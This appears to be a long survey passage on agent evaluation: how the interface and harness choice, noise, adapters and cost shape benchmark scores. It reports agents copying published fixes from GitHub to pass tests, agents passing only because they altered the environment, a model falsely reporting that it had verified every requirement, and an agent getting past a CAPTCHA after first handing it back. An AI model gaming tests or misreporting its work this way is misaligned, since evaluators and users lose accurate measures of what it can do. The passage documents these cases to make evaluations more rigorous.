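High scores on OSWorld show that agents have become good at using screens, but not whether they would do better with commands. That requires the same model to do the same tasks both ways. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, made such a comparison with Google's Gemini Flash models. They built software for four kinds of visual task and gave each program both a graphical interface and a text API with the same operations:

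| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Picking out parts of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Tracking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Agents scored higher through the screen on two tasks and lower on two, by at most four points. This is the best evidence that clicking itself no longer reduces a capable model's accuracy much. But the researchers designed the software for agents, with a few clear controls, and the tasks suit a screen because they are about pictures. An old accounting program with hundreds of menu items would be a harder test. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, on which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

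The gap has therefore nearly closed for at least some tasks where both interfaces offer the same operations and each step is simple. In the first half of 2026 it was still wide for long web tasks and for jobs that repeat an operation over many items, where a program can replace dozens of clicks. Those results come from GPT-5.4 and smaller models, so the gap may be narrower now. The most direct test would be to rerun *Programming with Pixels* with a current model and a time limit instead of a step limit.

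### What each test leaves out

A shell-only test leaves out software that has no command-line interface, as well as requirements that appear only in a picture or a running program. It can't measure whether an agent could use an unfamiliar application by looking at its screen. These omissions matter most for office and design work, and least for programming tasks where the code and instructions contain everything the agent needs.

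A screen-only test doesn't measure the work a model can do by writing programs. On long web tasks, GPT-5.4 earns a third of the credit using only the screen but can earn 60% with a terminal. A screen-only test also understates the model's speed, and a fixed limit on steps or time lowers a slow agent's score even if it would have finished the job.

The labels "shell-only" and "screen-only" can also mislead, because a screen agent can run commands in a terminal window and a shell agent can operate a display through code. To rule out one kind of work, testers must check what is on the machine as well as which tools they gave the model.

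## Why the best interface differs from model to model

Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two leading models. *Finding the Right Fit* reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5 solved five more Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 19 fewer in Pi. The study compared whole harnesses, not tools alone, but its logs show several specific causes of the differences, some of which are easy to mistake for limits of the model.

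### Two rankings on one benchmark

The researchers, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, ran five models in each of four harnesses: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. Each of these 22 pairings attempted three benchmarks, which makes 66 configurations. The benchmarks were 120 general command-line tasks, 99 tasks from professional work and the 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks that don't need a high-end graphics processor. These are the Terminal-Bench scores for Claude and GPT:

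| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.94 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.70 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.46 |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.16 |
| Native (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.35 |

A test with a 50% threshold would flag Claude but not GPT if run in OpenHands, and GPT but not Claude if run in any of the other harnesses.

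Each model had only one run per task, and with 63 tasks the standard error of a gap is about 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could therefore be due to chance, but GPT's lead in Pi and the 38-point swing between the two harnesses are too large to be. Cost also depended on the pairing of model and harness. In Pi, Claude cost $20.28 per task, more than four times as much as GPT, and scored half as high.

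A model's native harness was not reliably its best. Claude scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, though Claude Code gave it its highest score on the other two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points. On each of the three benchmarks, GPT scored higher in some other harness than in Codex, by 2.2 to 4.8 points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that native harnesses lower models' scores.

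In other work, models did clearly better in their native harness. In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) had agents write tests for changes to Java programs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 77.5% of 746 tasks in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-agent. The tests it wrote were about equally good in both, but 14.1% of the SWE-agent results contained no test, or an edit that the benchmark couldn't apply, while Claude Code had no such failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.9 points lower in SWE-agent for the same reason.

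### Commands that never return

*Finding the Right Fit* compared runs of the same model on the same Terminal-Bench task in different harnesses to find out why scores differed. The models were good at repairs. They started 180 of 192 responses to failures without prompting, and they fixed the problem in 116 of the 133 cases where they diagnosed or patched it. The outcome usually depended on whether the model received a usable report of the failure.

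Most harnesses stop any command that exceeds a time limit and return a message, but Pi's shell has no limit unless the model sets one. In 34 of Pi's runs on Terminal-Bench and the general command-line tasks, the last command never returned, so the model could not act again.

One of these tasks was to move text in an image. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the line that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for more input. In Pi, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds. Kimi then worked out what was missing from the script, found that GIMP had already saved the new image, checked it and passed, in a run that took 11 minutes in total. Kimi was a little lucky that the image existed, but the run in Pi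 isn't evidence that it couldn't recover from the mistake.

GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on 56 to 67% of its shell commands in Pi, which probably helps explain why such a sparse harness suits it. Hanging commands explain less of Claude's trouble there. Commands hung in 34 of the 915 runs that five models made in Pi on the two benchmarks, or about 4%. Claude solved 17 fewer Terminal-Bench tasks in Pi than in OpenHands, so hangs could account for the whole difference only if at least half of those 34 runs were Claude's on Terminal-Bench.

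### Runs stopped for repeating a mistake

OpenHands ends a run if the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, which saves money when the agent is truly stuck. In the study, this rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. Kimi accounted for 48 of the 55. It kept calling the OpenHands editor without the field that holds the file's new content.

In a Terminal-Bench task about repairing a payments system, Kimi finished its design, then sent the same incomplete edit four times. OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

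Kimi made the mistake, but the harness determined how much it lowered Kimi's score. OpenJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi avoided the error there. The 48 runs make up 17% of Kimi's 282 runs in OpenHands. If they had scored as well as Kimi's average run in openJiuwen, the 15-point gap between its average scores in the two harnesses would have shrunk by roughly nine points. An error message that named the missing field, or a warning before the stop, might have recovered some of those points.

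### Replies cut short

A model's reply can break off when it reaches a length limit. When this happens, Pi ends the run, OpenHands carries on, and openJiuwen keeps the unfinished reasoning and asks the model to continue. OpenJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn at least some credit.

Failed connections to the model's provider cut off replies in 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in Pi, and the study scored those runs as failures. Kimi's score of 11.1% in Pi, compared with 28.6% in openJiuwen, therefore partly reflects how well Pi handles a bad connection.

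A harness can also restart a model that has deliberately stopped. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, the model stopped and asked the user to complete it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero, but openJiuwen twice sent its standard message to continue working. The model then installed a speech recogniser, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and finished the task. An evaluator who used only Pi would have missed this ability, although handing the CAPTCHA back to a person was arguably the better behaviour.

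### Telling the harness's failures from the model's

A hung command and a wrong answer both score zero. Kimi could edit a simple image and repair the payments system, as the logs and its success in another harness show, but someone who saw only its scores on the image task in Pi and the payments task in OpenHands might conclude that it couldn't.

Other failures come from the model itself. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, its best harness. In 35 of them, it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared two different frames, found no mismatch and reported success, but 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. OpenJiuwen had prompted it to check all the requirements again, but Kimi repeated the faulty comparison.

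Logs don't always reveal why a model does better in one interface than another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran Kimi K2.7 four times on each of 100 simulated office tasks that span several days. It scored 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode but only about 12 in Codex and Pi, even though almost every run in those two harnesses ended normally. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, Kimi planned an action in its reasoning and then sent neither a tool call nor any text. These runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi runs, so this failure can't account for the 58-point gap, and the main cause remains unknown.

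### SWE-agent and plain bash with small models

The pairing can matter even more for small open models, which companies often use when they must keep their code on their own machines. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three such models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Devstral-Small | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 22 | 49 |
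| SWE-agent | 22 | 31 | 51 |
| OpenHands | 63 | 54 | 42 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 44 | 51 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 27 | 28 |
| Agentless | 39 | 17 | 23 |
| At least one harness | 79 | 64 | 62 |

The first four harnesses let the model choose its actions in a loop. AutoCodeRover has the model search the code and then write a fix, and Agentless follows a fixed sequence in which the model can't run commands. The researchers switched off tests that AutoCodeRover and Agentless can run on their own fixes, which may have lowered their scores.

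Of 100 tasks, Qwen solved 57 with mini-SWE-agent's plain bash and only 22 with SWE-agent, a gap too large to be chance. GLM did about equally well in both, with 49 and 51. Devstral solved 31 with SWE-agent and 22 with mini-SWE-agent, but that difference could be chance.

In 95% of Qwen's failures in SWE-agent, the agent stalled, repeated useless actions or ran out of steps or tokens before finishing a fix. It made a median of 169 model calls per task and used 87.8 million tokens for each task it solved, compared with 9.5 million tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

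Such loops made up a smaller share of other models' failures in SWE-agent, at 35% for GLM and 25% for Devstral. They also made up a smaller share of Qwen's failures in OpenHands, at 32%. The exact shares are uncertain because the two AI models that sorted the failures agreed on only 71% of them. Zhao and colleagues also tightened some harnesses' limits during the study to keep long runs manageable, and a larger budget might have let some of Qwen's failed attempts succeed.

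It would be natural to conclude that Qwen's coding models work best in plain bash. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, found the opposite for a smaller model in the same family. The study used 413 tasks in several programming languages and a recent version of SWE-agent, which has bash and an editor that replaces exact text instead of numbered lines:

| Model | Tasks solved in mini-SWE-agent | Tasks solved in SWE-agent |
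|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 63 | 102 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3 | 89 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 | 94 | 49 |

Qwen and Nemotron swap places depending on the harness. This is firmer evidence of a reversal than the comparison between Claude and GPT, because there are more tasks and Zarzycki also tested whether the results depended on how models and harnesses were paired. That test covered three models and four harnesses, and the effect was far too strong to be chance.

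The causes again differed by model. Mini-SWE-agent, as Zarzycki configured it, took shell commands from the visible part of each reply. Some replies from gpt-oss, a small open model from OpenAI, contained reasoning but no visible text, so it had no command to run. A ranking based only on mini-SWE-agent would make gpt-oss look barely able to program.

Gemma took actions on every task in both harnesses, but it left code changes on 345 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and only 195 in SWE-agent. About a quarter of those changes passed the tests in each harness. SWE-agent seems to have reduced how often Gemma produced a fix, with little effect on how good its fixes were.

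### Counting a task as solved if any harness solves it

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen solved 63 tasks in its best harness and 79 counting every task it solved in at least one of the six. By the same count, GLM rose from 51 to 62 and Devstral from 54 to 64. As the researchers point out, the combined totals include six attempts at every task, so the gains don't necessarily mean that each harness brings out different abilities. Each model might have solved as many tasks with six attempts in a single harness.

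Zhang and colleagues ran MiniMax M3 in OpenCode four times on 45 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 62.8% of them in an average run and 82.2% at least once. Repetition alone added 19 points, more than the 10 to 16 that the extra harnesses appeared to add in *Pairing Matters*. The combined totals also overstate what a person would get from one agent in one attempt, so they are a poor basis for setting a threshold for single-run success rates.

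### When the answer doesn't reach the grader

A benchmark needs some way to start the harness and collect its answer. The software that does this is called an adapter, and a poor one can hide most of an agent's ability. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 programming tasks. With a minimal adapter, the agent solved 19.3%. With a complete one, the same model and harness solved 71.2%. (These are averages of three runs. An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

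With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a diff, a text format that lists added and removed lines and their positions. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a diff unusable, and 69.1% of the submitted diffs failed to apply. With the complete adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark produced the diff with Git, a version-control program. Fewer than 1.5% of those diffs failed to apply.

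Of the diffs that did apply with the minimal adapter, about 62% solved the task. If the others had applied and solved the task at the same rate, the overall score would also have been about 62%, so formatting errors explain roughly four-fifths of the 52-point difference. The low score mostly measured GLM's skill at writing diffs by hand, which matters little to people who let an agent edit files.

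The best harness doesn't always change with the model. Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses with three models, once every harness had a complete adapter. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, although scores for the same model still varied by up to 24.3 points between harnesses. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three strong models also kept the same order across harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the harness changed success rates by at most eight points.

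### Strength, habits and training

Weaker models tend to be more sensitive to the harness, though this depends on how the test awards credit. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. No harness was best for all ten models. Models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

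Those scores include partial credit. For tasks completed in full, the correlation was +0.16, so strong models were no less sensitive to the harness than weak ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, fully completed 23.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 32.1% in Hermes. Whether a model reaches a threshold based on fully completed tasks could therefore depend on the harness, even for the strongest models.

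For nine of the ten models, average scores with the best and worst harness differed by only 5.0 to 9.5 points. Yao and colleagues also chose a harness for each model using one set of tasks, then tested the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by only about 2.5 points and hardly changed partial credit.

The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so a model has to read them through the shell, as other models did. In the logs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't offer, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. These calls occurred on only 33 tasks, too few to explain the entire 39-point gap. Even after Qwen found another way to read the files, it sometimes failed to produce the required work.

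Training may explain why a model asks for a tool it doesn't have. Zarzycki saw similar behaviour in Codex, whose prompt recommends an editing tool called `apply_patch` that Codex didn't offer in most of the runs. After an error message showed that the tool was unavailable, gpt-oss requested it again in 91.5% of cases and Qwen in 7.7%. Gpt-oss comes from the same company as Codex, so it may have learned to call the tool in training. The mismatch between prompt and tools might not arise in ordinary use, because the study gave Codex a generic model name, which switched off its settings for particular models.

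*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) gives a more general account, in which a model's performance in a harness depends on a ceiling, the best that any model could do there, and a mismatch, how far this model falls short of it. The ceiling is close to an interface's reach, and the mismatch resembles a lack of ease. In experiments with small web tasks, training gave a model preferences specific to the harness it trained in. A new harness could then have a higher ceiling and still produce a lower score, because the model hadn't learned to use it.

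Mu trained models further in the new harnesses that had lost such comparisons despite their higher potential performance, and every one then outperformed the original agent. A model's low score in an unfamiliar harness can therefore poorly predict how well it would perform after more training there.

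## Separating an interface effect from noise, test ceilings and cheating

Rerunning an agent with nothing changed can alter its results as much as switching its harness does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both effects on 45 hard programming tasks. Switching the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the agent with the same harness. Many small gaps between interfaces are therefore probably due to chance. An easy test also hides real differences between interfaces, and an agent with web access may produce a large gap by copying published answers.

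### Comparing task by task

The most precise comparison gives one model the same tasks through two interfaces and then looks at each task separately. A task that the model solves both times, or fails both times, does nothing to separate the interfaces. Suppose that, out of n tasks, the model solves b only through the first interface and c only through the second. The gap in score is

(b − c) / n

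Let d be the share of tasks whose outcome differs, (b + c) / n. If the interfaces are equally good, each of those tasks is like a coin toss that adds or subtracts one, and the standard error of the gap is roughly

√(d / n)

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on 642 programming tasks in both Pi and OpenCode. The model solved 6 tasks only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode, so OpenCode led by 11 tasks, or 1.7 points. The standard error is √(0.036 / 642), about 0.75 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.2 points. If the interface had no effect, those 23 tasks would split at least this unevenly about 3% of the time. But this was the only one of six such comparisons, covering two strong models, that was significant at the 5% level. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time even if the interface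 never had an effect.

The same formula gives the number of tasks a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the 5% level,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

If 13% of tasks have different outcomes under the two interfaces, detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.13 / 0.0025, or about 400 tasks. A 2-point gap takes about 2,500. These figures assume that both interfaces are tested on the same tasks. If each interface had a separate set of tasks and the model solved about half of them, detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 1,600 tasks per interface.

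Many comparisons of harnesses use 100 tasks or fewer. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs typically disagreed on only about six. Even if all six favoured the same harness, the result would barely be significant at the usual 5% level, since six coin tosses all land the same way 3.1% of the time. Five out of five would not be significant, because five tosses all land the same way 6.3% of the time. Liu and Han calculated that a test with so few tasks would miss a true gap of 13 points about half the time.

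Repeating the runs also reduces the noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes how Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, in which agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The results of a typical pairing varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

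### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, up from five in the version that Dickson reported. All seven attempted the 45 hard tasks, which would take a person at least an hour each. Four also attempted up to 445 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are the gaps on the larger set in points, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode |
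|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were equivalent within five points on every model, because all four intervals lie between −5 and 5. The average gap was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Liu and Han originally planned a ten-point margin and tightened it to five after the runs, so the intervals are a better guide than the word "equivalent".

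OpenCode was clearly worse with Qwen3.8-27B. The model's replies sometimes reached a length limit, after which Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. This ended 34 of the OpenCode runs, and all but one of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs. The rise fits this explanation but could still be due to chance.

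With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. Results on the larger set show that a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap, but the difference was no longer significant when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

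The choice of model had a clearer effect than the choice of harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26% of the hard tasks, twice as many as switching harnesses did. Agents also edited much the same files after a harness switch as after a rerun, but different models more often edited different files.

Liu and Han also removed tools within a single harness, Claude Code. They took out the file-editing tools in one test and the shell in another. Both times, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved was within one of its usual total. This isolates the interface better than switching whole harnesses does, but the tests used only the 45 hard tasks and could easily have missed a gap of several points.

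### How much of the variation the harness explains

Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 tasks, a total of 5,778 runs. They scored each run 1 or 0 and divided the variance of those scores by source:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairing of model and harness | 0.36% |
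| Remaining variation between runs and tasks | 65.0% |

The harnesses differed by more than 0.29 points, even though the harness's share looks negligible. Averaged over the three models, scores ranged from 92.2% in Pi to 95.2% in OpenCode. Inkling alone scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode, a difference of 7.5 points.

Shares of variance are small here because a single run can only pass or fail, and the outcome depends mostly on the task and chance. If an agent solved 45% of tasks with one harness and 55% with another, the choice of harness would explain just 1% of the variance in individual runs, even though a 10-point gap could easily decide whether a model reaches a threshold.

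The medical study *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, and attributed about a quarter of the variance to the harness and its pairing with the model. This share is larger than in the figures above, but the study averaged each agent's scores over the tasks before dividing the variance, which removes the differences between tasks and much of the random variation. Leaving the task and the remainder out of the SWE-Bench Pro figures gives a similar share, with the harness and pairing accounting for 0.65 of the remaining 3.30 percentage points, or about a fifth. Both calculations are valid, but a threshold applies to an average score, so the larger share is more relevant to it.

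The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers include. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, found a range across models 5.2 times as large as the range across harnesses. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for missing information, how often agents asked varied more across harnesses than across models. One unusual harness, NullClaw, accounted for 98.9% of the variance between harnesses.

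### Averages that hide opposite effects

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in up to five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Across 84,600 attempts, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points, and the median gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 47.9 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the median gaps were 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 points between models.

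Harnesses thus seem to matter more than models among the top-scoring models, but this is partly because the five models were picked for their high scores, which makes their scores similar. The gap between harnesses didn't shrink for these models, which is the more informative result.

Some of that gap is chance, since the best and worst of five noisy scores would probably differ even if the harnesses were equally good. But all five GPT models scored lowest in Claude Code, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the harnesses suited them equally well. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 55.4% there and 62.4 to 65.3% in the other four. Koc and colleagues caution that the harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and other software, so the scores can't show which difference is responsible.

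*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each developer's own harness with deepagents, which works with models from any developer. The 80 tasks were private or too recent to have been in the models' documented training data. The developer's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (95% interval −4.4 to 6.9). The study found no average difference but can't rule out one of several points.

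The average for Opus combines two opposite results. Its native harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The 80 tasks were also chosen to include every one on which the two native agents had disagreed in an earlier round, so the average is a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, if the pattern is real, either harness could score higher depending on the mix of tasks.

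### Why other studies find gaps of 20 points or more

The comparisons of office work, desktop applications and small models described earlier found much larger effects. The largest often came from interfaces that couldn't do part of the work. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode all include a shell, so they can do nearly the same range of programming tasks. The typed catalogues in the office studies were more limited. When Bechard and colleagues excluded the tasks their catalogues made impossible, the gap fell from 40 points to 21.

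A test that is too easy also shrinks the score gap between interfaces. Suppose a better interface multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.33. This would raise a score of 50% to 70%, but a score of 95% to only 97.8%. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95.6% in every harness, which left little room for a difference.

A test with many easy tasks can understate the effect of the interface. On the 51 hardest tasks in the set, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points, compared with about 6 points on the other 591 tasks. The exact size of the larger gap is uncertain with so few tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of the hard tasks in every harness, so the full test probably doesn't understate the effect by much for that model.

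Stronger models' scores often drop less in an unfamiliar harness, as Cuadron and Gupta found with their chains of programming requests. GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the four models they compared across harnesses, completed 29 points fewer chains in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. The other three stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in both Codex and OpenHands, though not always in Pi. But Claude Opus 5, a leading model, scored 27 points lower in Pi than in OpenHands in *Finding the Right Fit*.

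That comparison used 63 tasks with one scored run each, so some of the gap could be luck. If 13% of the tasks would change on a rerun, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 9 points. Even if twice as many tasks changed, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points. Random variation between runs can therefore explain many of the small gaps between harnesses, but not this one. The true gap may still be somewhat smaller than 27 points, because this was the largest drop among many comparisons, and the most extreme result is usually partly due to luck.

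Faults in the set-up can produce very large score gaps even when the model's ability is the same. Repairing the adapter between OpenClaw and its benchmark raised a score from about 19% to more than 70%, and some agents in Pi couldn't finish because commands never returned. The amount of context available to the model also affects scores. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that shortens old tool results and intervenes when the agent stalls. With a tight limit on context, these changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, or 17 percentage points. A limit that tight would put mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its history, at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have with a current model's full context.

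If a capable model scores 20 points lower in one of two harnesses that both offer a shell, the most likely explanations are a fault in that harness, a limit it imposes, or a poor match with the model's habits. Evaluators can check the logs for the first two.

### Similar scores at very different costs

Harnesses that score alike can differ widely in cost. Liu and Han calculated the average cost of an attempt at a hard task from each run's tokens and the developer's list prices. These are the first-run figures for four models:

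| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 yuan | 0.97 yuan | 0.56 yuan | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.86 yuan | 4.13 yuan | 2.41 yuan | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

In a second run, the cost ratio for GLM-5.3-Flash was 4.0. The extra spending did not detectably improve results. Over both runs, the model solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode.

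Token use depends on the fixed text that a harness sends with every step, the amount of history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history kept growing.

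Token counts alone predict cost poorly, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses, but its totals include cached text. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job, on the same model and service, cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mainly because the service reused far less cached text with Claude Code.

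Mistakes in recording cached text can also create a false cost difference. The first version of Arjmandi's study counted some cached text twice. It reported that each solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in the native harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. His corrected estimates are 1.3 to 1.6 times with Opus and 1.2 times with GPT-5.5. Which harness costs less with Opus is still uncertain, because 58 runs have no record of their token use.

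When a test limits spending, a difference in cost can lead to a difference in score. If one harness costs three times as much per step, its agent gets a third as many steps before reaching the limit. Two harnesses that tie without a spending limit could then fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Answers copied from the web

Most public programming tests come from real projects, and their solutions are usually on GitHub. An interface with web access therefore lets the agent pass without solving the problem.

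In early runs with the network open, Liu and Han found that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, or 71%. The agents passed in 96% of those runs, compared with 71% of the runs in which they never used the network. If the agents that copied would otherwise have passed 71% of the time, copying added about 18 percentage points to the overall score. This estimate is rough because agents may have looked up answers more often on the harder tasks.

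The same access had almost no effect on Claude models, which fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. Open web access can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as between interfaces. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from these runs and repeated the work offline.

Dan and colleagues had a similar problem while revising SWE-Bench Pro. One leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost successes equal 15.6 percentage points on the original set of 731 tasks.

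Some of the 114 might also have failed on an ordinary rerun, but another repair of the same benchmark shows that chance isn't the main cause. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which Dan and colleagues cite, blocking access to solutions turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Ordinary variation between runs would have produced roughly equal numbers of each.

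To prevent copying, Dan and colleagues wrote what they call a locked protocol. While the agent works, its environment can connect only to the service that runs the model. They also removed the fixes from each project's stored history and switched off web tools that run on outside servers, which a block on the agent's own computer wouldn't stop. The protocol can't stop a model from remembering a solution it saw in training.

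Blocking internet access can create false interface effects if the testers don't check that every harness still works. OpenCode, for instance, downloads its search program on first use, so two of its search tools fail offline. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Otherwise, they might have mistaken the effect of a missing download for an effect of the interface. Offline tests also rule out legitimate uses of the web, such as reading a library's documentation, so their scores may understate what a deployed agent could do.

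### Grading in a clean copy

Many benchmarks run their final tests in the environment where the agent has just worked. An agent with a shell can change almost anything there, including software that the tests depend on. A pass may then reflect the state of the environment instead of the quality of the agent's code.

To separate the two, the locked protocol saves the agent's changes to the project, applies them to a fresh copy and runs the tests there. Dan and colleagues found a few runs by Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling that had passed in the agent's own environment only because of changes outside the submitted code. All of these runs failed in the clean copy.

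Grading in a clean copy also prevents false failures. Dan and colleagues graded the comparison of three models and three harnesses in the agents' own environments. Two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, installed a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, from the one the tests needed. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt part of a project with the harness's version, and the tests then crashed whether or not the agent's solution was right.

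The crashes affected five of Kimi K3's runs in Pi and two in OpenCode. If all seven solutions were correct, the 11-task gap between its OpenCode and Pi scores would shrink to eight tasks, or 1.2 points. False passes could also have widened or narrowed the gap.

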